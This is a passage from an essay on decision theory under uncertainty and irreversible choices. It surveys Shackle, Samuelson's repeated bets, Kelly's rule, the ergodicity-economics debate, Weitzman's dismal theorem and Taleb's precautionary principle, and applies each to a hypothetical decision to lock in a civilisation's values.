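Shackle had some early sympathisers, including the economist William Baumol. Zappia (2022), in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*, quotes a note that Baumol sent Shackle at Christmas 1950. Baumol complained that Jacob Marschak, an early advocate of the axioms, thought rational people must maximize average utility "even on a non-repeated decision!" Baumol later accepted expected utility.

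In his 1951 survey of decision theory, Kenneth Arrow treated Shackle's theory as the only formal alternative to probability worth examining, and rejected it. At a 1955 conference in Pittsburgh, which Shackle could not attend, Tjalling Koopmans said he would have liked more attention to Savage's axioms and suggested empirical studies to decide between the two theories. The economist Albert Hart objected that without subjective probabilities, economists' models would be so intractable that "analysis would be paralysed". His objection gives economists a reason to want people to have subjective probabilities, but it doesn't show that a person facing a crucial decision has them.

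Only the psychologist Ward Edwards defended Shackle at the conference. Edwards had experimental evidence that people's degrees of belief do not add up as probabilities must, and thought someone might build a theory of utility that did not require them to. Zappia and Basili (2005) argue in *Shackle versus Savage* that Shackle's theory could have been a better rival to Savage's if he had properly developed the suggestions of Edwards and other critics.

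After using bets to answer Shackle, Ellsberg described others that pose a problem for Savage's theory. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most of the people he asked preferred to bet on the known urn, whether they were betting on red or on black. No degrees of belief can explain both preferences, because red and black in the unknown urn would each need a probability below one half. These people violate Savage's axioms, and according to Zappia many of them stood by their choices after thinking it over. The lock-in is much more like the unknown urn. A group might accept a 0.85 chance of success calculated from thousands of past cases but refuse the same gamble when the 0.85 is its own best judgement.

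The American economist Paul Davidson revived Shackle's worry in an article of 1982–83, this time in the language of statistics. A process is *ergodic* if the average over time for one path equals the average over all possible paths at one moment. Past data are then a reliable guide to the future. Davidson argued that crucial decisions, such as an entrepreneur's introduction of a new technology, change the process that produced the data. Much of economic life is therefore *nonergodic*, and people cannot safely project past frequencies forward. (The word later became central to a different argument, about how reinvested wealth grows.)

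Davidson's argument is a good reason not to estimate the group's chance of success from historical frequencies. Davidson also classed Savage's theory among those that assume an ergodic world, but Savage's postulates are about preferences among acts and do not require the world to be ergodic.

Like Shackle, Davidson treated knowledge and uncertainty as opposites with nothing in between. Jochen Runde objected, as Crocco reports, that this leaves no room for the "sensible expectations" Davidson thought people form in a nonergodic world. Davidson thought people cope with an unknowable future by relying on institutions such as contracts and money. Money is useful partly because its holder can put off a decision until more is known, a freedom that a group gives up when it locks in a choice.

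### A hundred bets over lunch

The American economist Paul Samuelson took the probabilities as given and asked whether being able to repeat a bet should change anyone's decision to take it. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he describes offering some colleagues at lunch a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One of them refused, because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. He thought the law of large numbers would make him virtually sure to come out ahead.

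He was right about the odds. A hundred bets make money if he wins at least 34, which has a probability above 0.999. His expected gain is $5,000, but he could lose as much as $10,000. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximizer who would refuse the single bet at every wealth level the series could reach must also refuse the series.

Let u(w) be the colleague's utility when his wealth is w. He refuses the single bet at wealth w if

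½u(w + 200) + ½u(w − 100) < u(w).

The assumption is that this holds at every wealth level from which he might have to make one of the bets. With a hundred bets, he could begin the last one with anywhere from $9,900 less than his starting wealth to $19,800 more.

Start with a series of two. If he wins the first bet he has w + 200, and by assumption he would do better to stop there than to bet again. If he loses he has w − 100, and he would again do better to stop. Two bets are therefore worse than one, and one is worse than none:

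¼u(w + 400) + ½u(w + 100) + ¼u(w − 200) < ½u(w + 200) + ½u(w − 100) < u(w).

The same reasoning applies to a hundred bets. Whatever wealth he has after 99 bets, the hundredth lowers his expected utility, so a hundred bets are worse than 99. By the same argument, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to one, which is worse than none. The proof holds despite the high probability of a gain because, for someone with this utility function, the rare losses are bad enough to outweigh the likely gain.

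But very few people could meet the condition. Suppose each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If the colleague refuses the bet at wealth w, gaining $200 would add less utility than losing $100 would take away, so the average dollar gained is worth less than half the average dollar lost. An extra dollar at w + 200 is therefore worth less than half as much as an extra dollar at w − 100. If he would refuse at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar more than halves each time he becomes $300 richer, and after $3,000 it is less than a thousandth of what it was. By comparison, a person with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would accept the single bet at any wealth above $200.

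Samuelson warned in his last footnote that a long series of bets might be worth taking if single bets become acceptable at higher incomes and losses at lower incomes are not infinitely bad. These conditions could have held for his colleague. Suppose he values each dollar above his present wealth at 1 unit and each dollar below it at 2.5. The single bet is then worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so he refuses it. Two bets are worth ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = +25, so he accepts them. His choices are consistent, because after winning the first bet he would be glad to make the second.

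Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, reports that others published counterexamples with this kind of kinked utility function in the 1980s. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that expected-utility maximizers will quite commonly accept a long series of good bets. Ross requires that the utility lost through losing bets has a limit and the utility gained through winning has none. Whelan finds the opposite for people with a smooth utility curve who become steadily more willing to take a bet of a given size as they get richer. With a utility of −1/w, for example, a person needs $401 of wealth to accept Samuelson's bet once and $1,103 to accept it 11 times. Whelan proves the result only for small bets, and supports it for larger ones with calculations for particular cases.

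The square-root group in the lock-in example doesn't meet Samuelson's condition either. It refuses to gamble with humanity's only future, but it would lock in if there were a second world with a certain value of 80 and it cared about the square root of the total. Gambling with the first world would then have an expected utility of 0.85 × √180 + 0.15 × √80, or about 12.75, compared with √160, or about 12.65, for caution. The group would still face only one gamble, but a failure would no longer leave it with nothing. So an expected-utility maximizer can have a reason, unrelated to averages, to treat a gamble with the whole future differently from the same gamble in a larger universe.

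Samuelson also considered whether his colleague was following another rule, that of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. Under this rule, a person should accept a 0.51 chance of winning a million dollars with a 0.49 chance of losing a million, and the group should lock in at any probability of success above one half, however bad failure would be. The rule can also produce circular preferences. Suppose gamble X pays $1 with probability 0.51 and loses $10 otherwise, while gamble Z loses $1 with probability 0.51 and pays $10 otherwise. The rule ranks X above doing nothing, and doing nothing above Z. But if the two gambles are independent, it also ranks Z above X, because Z has the better outcome about 74% of the time.

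Samuelson suspected that his colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles its largest possible loss. If it instead insures the same ships and brings in more owners to share the losses, each owner's risk falls. The colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1, which have an expected gain of $50 and a largest possible loss of $100. Any expected-utility maximizer with a smooth utility curve will accept a small enough piece of a favourable bet. A civilisation could similarly divide its risk by letting different regions live under different values, if a failure in one could not spread to the rest, but locking everyone into the same values would rule this out.

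### What waiting is worth

Samuelson assumed that his colleague had to complete the whole series and could learn nothing about the coin along the way. But in many irreversible choices, the chooser can learn more before committing. Two 1974 papers showed how to include this chance to learn in an expected-value calculation.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that people could develop but never restore, and whose future value is uncertain. If people preserve it for now, they can decide whether to develop it after learning more about its value. Preserving it therefore has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called *quasi-option value*. Even a risk-neutral planner who ignores the chance to learn will leave this value out and sometimes develop land that should have stayed wild.

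The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the "irreversibility effect". Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible option too often. In the lock-in example, averaging replaces the gamble with a guaranteed 85, so there seems to be nothing left to find out.

Suppose the group can test its design perfectly before locking in, and can still choose either original option afterwards. With probability 0.85 the test shows that the values are right, and the group locks in a future worth 100. With probability 0.15 it shows that they are wrong, and the group takes the slow path, which is worth 80. Before subtracting any loss from testing, the expected value is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 80 = 97. Without the test, the group's best option has an expected value of 85. Even a risk-neutral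 group should therefore wait if the loss from testing is less than 12.

The group also loses the same 12 because the choice is irreversible. If it could lock in now, discover any mistake at once and switch to the slow path without loss, it would get 97 without a test. The square-root group would give up even more for the test, up to almost 17, because without it the group would settle for 80.

A less reliable test is worth less. If a test passes every good design and catches two-thirds of the bad ones, the expected value is 0.85 × 100 + 0.10 × 80 + 0.05 × 0 = 93, so the test is worth 8 to the risk-neutral group. A test has value only if some result would change the choice. For the risk-neutral group, that result must bring the probability of success below 0.80.

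Waiting can also be irreversible, because a rival may lock in a worthless future first. If the delay gave a rival more than about a 12% chance of doing so, the risk-neutral group should lock in its own choice immediately, even if the perfect test were free.

These calculations answer the complaint that expected-value reasoning neglects irreversibility. But learning eventually stops, either because no further test is worth running or because some faults would show only after the system was in charge. A design that passes the less reliable test has about a 94.4% probability of being right. The group must then choose between locking it in, with a 5.6% risk of permanent loss, and taking the slow path, which guarantees a future worth 80. Both the risk-neutral group and the square-root group would lock in. A more cautious group, whose utility for a future worth 80 is 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1,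 would still take the slow path. The value of waiting gives no reason to think that either choice is wrong.

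## 1956 to 2026: growth rates over time and the ergodicity critique

Samuelson's colleague considered bets of a fixed size, $200 against $100. Investors and serious gamblers can usually stake more after a win and less after a loss, so their results compound. A person who maximizes expected wealth on each bet of this kind can be almost certain to go broke. One response, dating from the 1950s, is to maximize the rate at which wealth grows over time. Some recent advocates of this rule think it exposes a mistake in expected-utility theory itself.

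### Kelly's share

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their money gamblers should stake on each of a long series of favourable bets. Suppose each bet wins with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p. A win pays b dollars for every dollar staked, and a loss takes the stake. A gambler who starts with W₀ and always stakes a share f will have, after n bets and k wins,

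W₀(1 + bf)ᵏ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The order of wins and losses makes no difference. The average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is (k/n) ln(1 + bf) + (1 − k/n) ln(1 − f). By the law of large numbers, k/n approaches p, so this growth rate approaches

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f).

The rate is highest where its slope, pb/(1 + bf) − q/(1 − f), equals zero. Solving for f gives Kelly's rule, f = p − q/b.

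For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, the best share of wealth to stake is 0.6 − 0.4 = 20%, and typical wealth then grows by about 2% per bet. A gambler who stakes more than about 39% each time will typically get poorer, even though every bet is favourable. Someone who maximizes expected wealth stakes everything each time. After ten bets, their expected wealth is 6.2 times their starting wealth, but they have a 99.4% chance of having nothing.

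Kelly's rule uses the same function as Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, but the logarithm appears only because the gains multiply. The rule does not depend on an extra dollar mattering less to a rich person.

### Growth as one preference among many

In a long enough series of bets, a gambler who follows Kelly's rule will almost certainly end up richer than one who always stakes any other share of their wealth. Samuelson spent years arguing that this doesn't mean everyone with a long horizon should follow the rule. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, quotes a 1974 paper in which Samuelson and the economist Robert Merton criticized writers who hoped to use the law of large numbers to justify replacing people's varied utility functions with the logarithm.

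If a gambler with square-root utility faces the same 60% bets and stakes a share f of their wealth, the expected utility of one bet is proportional to 0.6√(1 + f) + 0.4√(1 − f), which is highest when f is 5/13, or about 38%. The expected utility of n bets at the same share is proportional to the nth power of that expression, so 38% is also the best share when a million bets remain. This gambler's typical wealth hardly grows, and they will almost certainly finish far behind someone who stakes 20%. They accept this because they care enough about the small chance of an enormous fortune. A more cautious gambler, with utility −1/w at wealth w, stakes only about 10%.

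All three gamblers agree about the odds and understand the law of large numbers. Kelly's rule is right for the one with logarithmic utility, and the other two would have to change their preferences to follow it. Being almost certain to finish ahead is attractive, but that probability doesn't measure how far ahead or behind a person might be. Samuelson's colleague would have ignored the same information if he had chosen whichever option was more likely to leave him better off.

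### Peters's coin

The physicist Ole Peters has revived the growth rule with a more ambitious argument. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) describes a bet on a fair coin that increases a player's wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. The expected multiplier on wealth is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% over two tosses, or about 5% per toss.

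A player who starts with $100 and tosses the coin 100 times has an expected wealth of about $13,150. With the most likely result, 50 heads and 50 tails, they end up with 52 cents, and their chance of finishing with more than $100 is only about 14%. A few extraordinarily lucky players account for nearly all of the expected value. (Kelly's rule would have the player risk only a quarter of their wealth on each toss, in which case it typically grows by about 0.6% per toss.)

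Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, explain the difference in terms of ergodicity. If the coin always added $50 or took away $40, the player's average gain per toss would approach the expected gain of $5, so the change in wealth would be ergodic. When the coin multiplies wealth, the change in dollars is not ergodic, but the change in the logarithm of wealth is. The average change in the logarithm approaches ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.053 per toss. Davidson uses "nonergodic" differently, for an economy whose past is a poor guide to its future, whereas the probabilities of Peters's coin never change and the player knows them.

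Peters and Gell-Mann therefore propose defining a rational person as one who maximizes the growth of wealth over time. This means maximizing expected wealth when gains add and the expected logarithm of wealth when they multiply. On this definition, no utility function is needed, because a person's circumstances determine which quantity to average. The research programme built on this idea, *ergodicity economics*, also holds that people behave roughly this way.

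Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, sum up their complaint as "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". This fairly describes someone with linear utility who keeps tossing the coin, since their actual utility will almost certainly fall, but it doesn't describe expected-utility maximizers in general. In *Ergodicity economics*, Collins considers a player with $100 and logarithmic utility. A single toss has an expected utility of 4.55, compared with 4.61 for keeping the money, so this player won't toss the coin even once. The coin is a good argument against risk neutrality about money, which Bernoulli had already rejected in 1738.

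### The Copenhagen experiment

If people maximize growth, they should be more cautious when gains and losses multiply than when they add up. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this prediction with 18 participants in Copenhagen. Each participant came in on two days and received 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, at the start of each. They first viewed a series of images to learn how each one affected their money. On one day every image added or subtracted a fixed sum, and on the other every image multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor. They then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles, each with an equal chance of producing either of two images, without seeing the results. At the end of the day, the experimenters picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied their outcomes to the participant's money.

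Meder and colleagues summarized each person's choices with a risk-aversion number, which is 0 for linear utility, 0.5 for the square root and 1 for the logarithm. The growth rule predicts 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day, whereas a fixed utility function predicts the same number on both. The most likely values were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. All the participants were closer to the growth rule's prediction than to the fixed utility function's prediction of no change.

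The raw choices fit the growth rule less closely. Linear and logarithmic utility ranked the gambles differently in 25 of the 312 choices. On the multiplicative day, participants chose the gamble with higher expected logarithmic utility in 72% of these cases, as the rule predicts. On the additive day, the rule predicts a clear preference for the gamble with higher expected linear utility, but participants split almost evenly.

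Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, object that Meder and colleagues tested expected-utility theory incorrectly. Meder and colleagues treated each gamble as if it paid out immediately, but participants received only a final sum that depended on ten random gambles, and the theory should apply to that sum. Doctor and colleagues add that participants would have found the effect of multiplying much harder to predict than that of adding. This alone might have made them more cautious, because people tend to avoid gambles whose odds they cannot judge, as Ellsberg showed with his urns.

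Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Peters, have since run a larger experiment designed to address such criticisms. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* reports the results for 58 participants, using methods registered in advance. This time participants saw their wealth on the screen, it changed after each of the 160 choices in a session, and their payment was proportional to their final wealth. The group's estimated risk aversion was 0.10 in the additive session and 1.06 in the multiplicative one, and it rose for all 58 people. Individual temperament also mattered, because people who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be more cautious in the other.

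Skjold and colleagues also describe two related experiments. In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) found that people were more cautious with multiplicative gambles only when they had to decide quickly. In a game that tested Kelly's rule, players staked an average of about 15% of their money when the best share was 20%, though their stakes varied widely.

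The larger experiment is strong evidence that people adjust their choices to whether gains add or multiply, but it is less clear that their utility functions change. A participant might have a fixed logarithmic utility for the final payment and expect to finish well ahead. In the multiplicative session, each gamble scales the whole payment, so this person is as cautious as the growth rule predicts. In the additive session, each gamble adds or subtracts a fixed sum, which matters less to someone who expects many further gains, so the same person would look closer to risk-neutral without any change in their utility function. Both experiments also involved hundreds of choices, so they provide little evidence about how people approach a decision they will never face again, and even less about how they should.

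### The economists' objections

Doctor and colleagues also think Peters misunderstands expected utility. Peters objects that nobody can collect the average result across all possible worlds, since a person lives in only one. Doctor and colleagues reply that the theory doesn't require anyone to. A person choosing between uncertain options has to imagine outcomes that may not happen, and expected utility is a way of weighing them. It applies to one person making one decision, with no averaging over people or time.

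Peters and Adamou still regard this average as irrelevant to the chooser, because only one of the imagined worlds will happen. That would be a serious problem if the only reason to maximize expected utility were that people eventually receive the average. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof doesn't assume that anyone receives it. Someone who rejects their conclusion has to reject at least one of the four axioms, and the fact that only one outcome will happen doesn't contradict any of them.

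The growth rule also gives strange advice over short periods. Doctor and colleagues imagine a person with $10,000 who must choose between two three-round processes. The first divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves them with practically nothing. In each round of the second, their wealth is multiplied by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise divided by 10 to the power of 200,000. The growth rule recommends the first process, even though the second has a better than 99.9% chance of leaving them with $10 million.

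The growth rule still favours the first. Measured in powers of ten, its growth rate is −3 per round, while the second's is about 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000 = −19. This ranking might make sense over a million rounds, because the disaster would almost certainly happen many times, but over three rounds it almost certainly won't happen at all. A defender of the growth rule can say that it was never meant for so few rounds, but that defence would also exclude one-time choices.

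Toda's main complaint is that ergodicity economics makes too few testable predictions. Toda considers an investor who divides money between shares and a safe asset. To maximize growth, the investor should put a fraction (μ − r)/σ² of their wealth into shares, where μ is the expected return on shares, r is the safe return and σ measures how much share prices fluctuate. Expected-utility theory divides this fraction by the investor's risk aversion. If the expected return on shares is 6 percentage points above the safe return and σ is 20%, every growth-maximizing investor should put 150% of their wealth into shares, borrowing the extra 50%. An expected-utility maximizer with a risk aversion of 3 should invest 50%.

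Toda then supposes that the investor also earns a salary, spends money along the way and eventually retires. Economists routinely solve such problems with expected utility, but Toda doubts that they can be solved with the growth rule, because a person who wants to spend money is not simply trying to make it grow.

The theory predicted risk aversion of 0 and 1 before Skjold and colleagues ran their experiment, so "pseudoscience" is too harsh a word for it. Peters and Adamou have also extended the growth rule beyond adding and multiplying. They show that each of a very wide range of utility functions corresponds to a way wealth could change over time. A person whose wealth changes that way will make the same choices whether they maximize growth or the corresponding expected utility. But this does not answer Toda's question about someone who wants to spend their wealth as well as grow it.

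In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as the old growth rule "with a new metaphysical justification". They argue that the growth rule is always incompatible with expected-utility theory and that any general theory of choice under uncertainty must include psychology. In *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) respond that Ford and Kay mistakenly think the growth rule applies only when no measurable uncertainty remains. They say uncertainty is large in the cases the rule covers. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay answer that Hulme and colleagues misread them and that their original criticism still stands.

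After 10,000 tosses of Peters's coin, the growth rate per toss will probably be within about 0.005 of −0.053, so almost everyone's wealth shrinks at nearly the same rate. But small differences in the rate add up over so many tosses, and one standard deviation of luck changes a player's final wealth by a factor of nearly 10²⁰. How much the uncertainty matters therefore depends on whether the player cares about the growth rate or the money, which is a question about preferences.

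### Two tosses as one gamble

Ergodicity economists often contrast a repeated gamble, which they analyse over time, with the isolated gamble of standard decision theory. In a separate comment, Ford points out that anyone can restate a repeated gamble as an isolated one. For a player who cares only about final wealth, two tosses of Peters's coin are identical to a single gamble with a 25% chance of losing 64% of one's wealth, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of gaining 125%. A hundred tosses are likewise one gamble with 101 possible results.

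So expected-utility theory can handle repetition without special treatment. A risk-neutral player will accept the combined gamble, which has an expected multiplier of 1.1025, and a player with logarithmic utility will refuse it. Each would make the same choice about a single toss. Samuelson's theorem about the lunchtime bets also applies here, because Peters's stakes grow with the player's wealth. A player with logarithmic utility refuses the toss at every level of wealth, and so must refuse any series of tosses.

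The equivalence is also a problem for using one rule for repeated gambles and another for single ones, because a bookmaker could change which rule applies by describing the same probabilities and prizes differently.

### When there is no next round

Peters and Gell-Mann mostly dismiss the idea of a one-time gamble. They think it is a mistake to treat a gamble as if it took place outside time, because its result affects what a person can do afterwards. "If we lose our house, we cannot bet the house again," they write. They allow one exception, a coin toss after which the player will drop dead, and say their methods were not developed for it.

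The lock-in is much closer to that exception than to an investment. There are no further gambles after extinction, and although civilisation may go on making choices for billions of years after a successful lock-in, it will never again choose its basic values. Peters and Gell-Mann are right that the group should consider everything that follows from its decision, but the figures of 100, 80 and 0 already include this, since each measures the whole future.

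Under Peters and Adamou's criterion, a person should choose the process whose probability of being ahead of every alternative approaches 1 over time. Locking in has a 0.85 probability of being ahead of the slow path after a century, and the same probability after a billion years. The slow path's probability of being ahead stays at 0.15. Since neither probability approaches 1, neither option meets the criterion.

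They describe maximizing growth as preferring more wealth to less "in situations where the passage of time reduces uncertainty". Over repeated tosses of Peters's coin, good and bad luck gradually cancel out and the growth rate settles. A lock-in happens only once, and no later luck can offset its outcome. Peters and Adamou also exclude processes that can get permanently stuck in one of several regimes with different long-run growth rates. A civilisation whose values, good or bad, are fixed forever fits that description fairly well.

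The ergodicity critique's objection to expected value therefore also applies to its own growth rule. The long-run justification for expected value and the growth rule both rely on averages, over gambles and rounds respectively, that the group will never face. If averages are relevant only because of repetition, neither is relevant here.

A defender could drop the argument from repetition and recommend logarithmic utility for the value of the future. As with Bernoulli's logarithm, any option with some chance of a worthless future then scores minus infinity, so the group must refuse to lock in, however good the odds. But the slow path would not be certain either. If it carries even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, it also scores minus infinity, and the group can no longer rank the two options. The group also could not rank a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction against a 99% risk.

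Giving the bad future a small positive value avoids the infinity, but the choice depends heavily on that value. If the bad future is worth 1, a group with logarithmic utility will lock in when the probability of success is above about 95%. The threshold rises to nearly 98% if the bad future is worth 0.01, and to nearly 99% if it is worth a millionth. Nobody could estimate the value of a ruined future that precisely. A future worse than nothing, such as one full of permanent suffering, has a negative value, for which the logarithm is undefined.

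Kelly's gamblers avoid these problems because they never stake everything on a bet they might lose. Kelly's rule would be sensible for the group too if it could stake only part of its 80-point future on the lock-in. Each point staked would gain 0.25 points with probability 0.85 and be lost otherwise, so the best share to stake is 0.85 − 0.15/0.25, or a quarter. A quarter of civilisation would lock in its values while the rest took the slow path, and the future would be worth 85 points if the values were right and 60 if they were wrong. This would work only if a failure in one part could not spread to the others. Kelly's rule is of little use when the choice is all or nothing, because it is a rule for deciding how much to stake.

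### An attempt to rescue longtermism

*Longtermism* is the view that improving the very long-term future is a major moral priority. Many longtermists reason with expected value, which can lead to alarming conclusions. A standard example is a button with a 51% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 49% chance of ending the world. Pressing it has an expected value of 1.02 times present happiness, so a risk-neutral person should press it and keep pressing for as long as the world survives.

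One longtermist proposal used ergodicity economics to avoid this result without abandoning risk neutrality entirely. It recommended expected value for one-time choices and for choices whose effects add up, and the growth rule for repeated choices whose effects multiply. If the button had a 90% chance of doubling happiness and someone pressed it 200 times, the world's chance of surviving would be less than one in a billion. The growth rule forbids this, even though it would multiply expected happiness by about 10⁵¹. The same reasoning was meant to discourage funders of risky research, such as collecting dangerous viruses to prepare vaccines, from approving one project after another because each looks good in expectation.

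Critics answered that an ordinary curved utility function already gives this kind of caution. With square-root utility, pressing the 51% button has an expected utility of 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, compared with 1 for leaving it alone. Pressing the 90% button would still be worthwhile, at 1.27, so refusing it requires a more sharply curved function. Critics also argued that a risk-neutral person has no reason to object to the 200 presses, because such a person thinks the tiny chance of a vastly happier world is worth the near-certainty of destruction. If that seems monstrous, the natural conclusion is that the person should not be risk-neutral, whether they press once or 200 times.

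Because the proposal leaves one-time choices to expected value, it still implies that people should press the 51% button once and that the group should lock in. Ford's point about combining tosses raises a further problem. Someone could replace the 200 presses with one press of a new button that has the same tiny chance of multiplying happiness by 2²⁰⁰ and otherwise ends the world. The proposal would forbid the 200 presses but require the single one, although both offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

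Another argument for the proposal was that extinction might be infinitely bad, because it would eliminate every future generation, and that expected value breaks down when losses are infinite. But a future with no fixed end can still have a finite expected value. If each year is worth 1 and humanity faces a constant extinction risk of λ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−λt), and the expected value of the future is 1/λ. With a risk of 0.1% per year, that is 1,000 years' worth of value. The expected value becomes infinite only if the value of each year grows at least as fast as the chance of reaching it falls. A critic of the proposal doubted that it could, given finite matter and energy.

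Ford also objected to treating ruin as a special case that calls for a different rule. Suppose a gambler has an edge over a casino and plans to give the winnings to charity, but has limited cash. If they lose it early, they cannot play again that night, so going broke is an absorbing state in this problem. It is hard to believe that they should use one theory of rational choice if the casino takes only cash and another if it accepts credit cards. Ford also argued that if the mere possibility of ruin ruled out ordinary calculation, people could hardly calculate about anything, since an asteroid might always destroy the world.

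## 2009 to 2020: the argument that ruin must never be risked

Ford thought ruin needs no special rule. Others have argued that it does, either because a terrible enough outcome can dominate a cost-benefit calculation even when it is very unlikely, or because people who keep taking small risks of ruin will eventually be ruined.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) considered a society that does not know how much it will be able to consume in about two centuries, after damage from climate change. The society's utility falls without limit as its consumption approaches zero.

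If the logarithm of future consumption followed a bell curve with a known spread, disasters would be so improbable that the expected loss would be finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited observations, and it might be much larger than they think. This uncertainty gives the distribution a *fat tail*, meaning the probability of extreme results falls off slowly. On a bell curve, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. For a forecaster who has estimated the spread from 11 observations, it is roughly a thousand times higher.

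Whether the expected loss is finite depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse. The economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, works through a simplified version. Near zero, the probability density of consumption c is proportional to c^k, and utility is proportional to −c^(1−α), where α measures risk aversion. With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, each halving of consumption makes the loss about 2.8 times as large but 5.7 times less likely. Each halving therefore adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total is finite. With α = 3.5 and k = 1, each halving makes the loss about 5.7 times as large but only 4 times less likely, so each adds more than the one before and the total is infinite. In general, the expected loss is infinite if α is at least k + 2.

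In Weitzman's model, worse disasters are less likely, but their probability always falls too slowly to offset the greater harm. By his *dismal theorem*, there is therefore no upper limit on the amount people should give up today for one more guaranteed unit of future consumption, however many observations they have collected.

Weitzman got a finite answer by putting a floor under consumption, so he did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. The floor depends on how highly a society values its own survival. With a risk aversion of 2, a society that values survival at 1,000 times its current consumption should give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that would end all life. By the same formula, the figure is 33% if survival is worth 100 times current consumption and 98% if it is worth 10,000 times. Expected-utility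 theory gives a definite answer in each case, but nobody knows which valuation to use.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, answered that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, one of which is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In his 2010 paper, Nordhaus imagined that deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. A society with Weitzman's original utility function would pay this even if the probability of impact were 10⁻²⁰ or far smaller. Nordhaus would instead treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. This view fits Savage's postulates, which imply that utility is bounded.

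The theorem also requires a fat enough tail. Nordhaus looked at ten-year falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases, which is surprisingly common, but larger falls quickly became rare. He judged that the theorem would apply only if people's risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. These data are weak evidence about extinction because every country in the sample could still trade with other countries and ask them for help.

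Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepted that economists can easily remove the infinity by limiting utility or cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on where they set the limit or cutoff. He wanted economists to keep doing cost-benefit analysis but to admit how much their results depend on guesses about extremes.

Both points are correct, but neither settles the lock-in example. Its worst outcome has a fixed value of 0 and a probability of 15%, so no long tail of ever-worse disasters can dominate the expected-utility sum.

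### Taleb's precautionary principle

Weitzman still wanted to weigh costs against benefits. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues argue that this is a mistake whenever an action could bring irreversible ruin to a whole system, such as human extinction. They would place the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action and forbid it unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. The rule covers only harm that can spread, so they exempt small-scale nuclear power, because its accidents stay local, but not genetically modified crops, whose genes can escape into the wild.

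One of their arguments is that harm lasting forever is infinite, so any chance of it outweighs any gain. They take gains to be "necessarily finite". But a successful lock-in would also last forever, so by the same reasoning its benefits would be infinite and the calculation would give no answer. A permanent loss can also be finite, for example if there is a constant yearly risk of extinction. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson quotes John Broome's answer to Weitzman's assumption that catastrophes can be bad without limit: "We are a finite species living on a finite planet".

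*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) applied the principle to COVID-19. The death tolls of past pandemics have such a fat tail that a curve fitted to them has no finite average. The true average must be finite because deaths cannot exceed the world's population, but a few enormous pandemics could account for most of it. Taleb and colleagues therefore want "evidence of no harm" before anyone takes a risk that threatens survival.

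They also think that uncertainty strengthens the case for caution, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off the plane. This is true of climate change if each extra degree does more damage than the last, because a wider range of possible temperatures then raises the expected damage. But it is not true of every choice. If the group in the lock-in example thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 0.75 or 0.95, the expected value of locking in is still 85.

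A group that distrusts its own probabilities could use a rule that Stefánsson describes, *maxmin expected utility*, which rates each option by its lowest expected utility under any reasonable set of probabilities. If the reasonable chances of success ranged from 0.75 to 0.95, locking in would be rated at only 75, and even a group with linear utility would take the slow path. The rule is more cautious than maximizing expected utility, but it does not forbid risking ruin. If the lowest reasonable chance of success were 0.85, the same group would lock in.

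### How small risks add up

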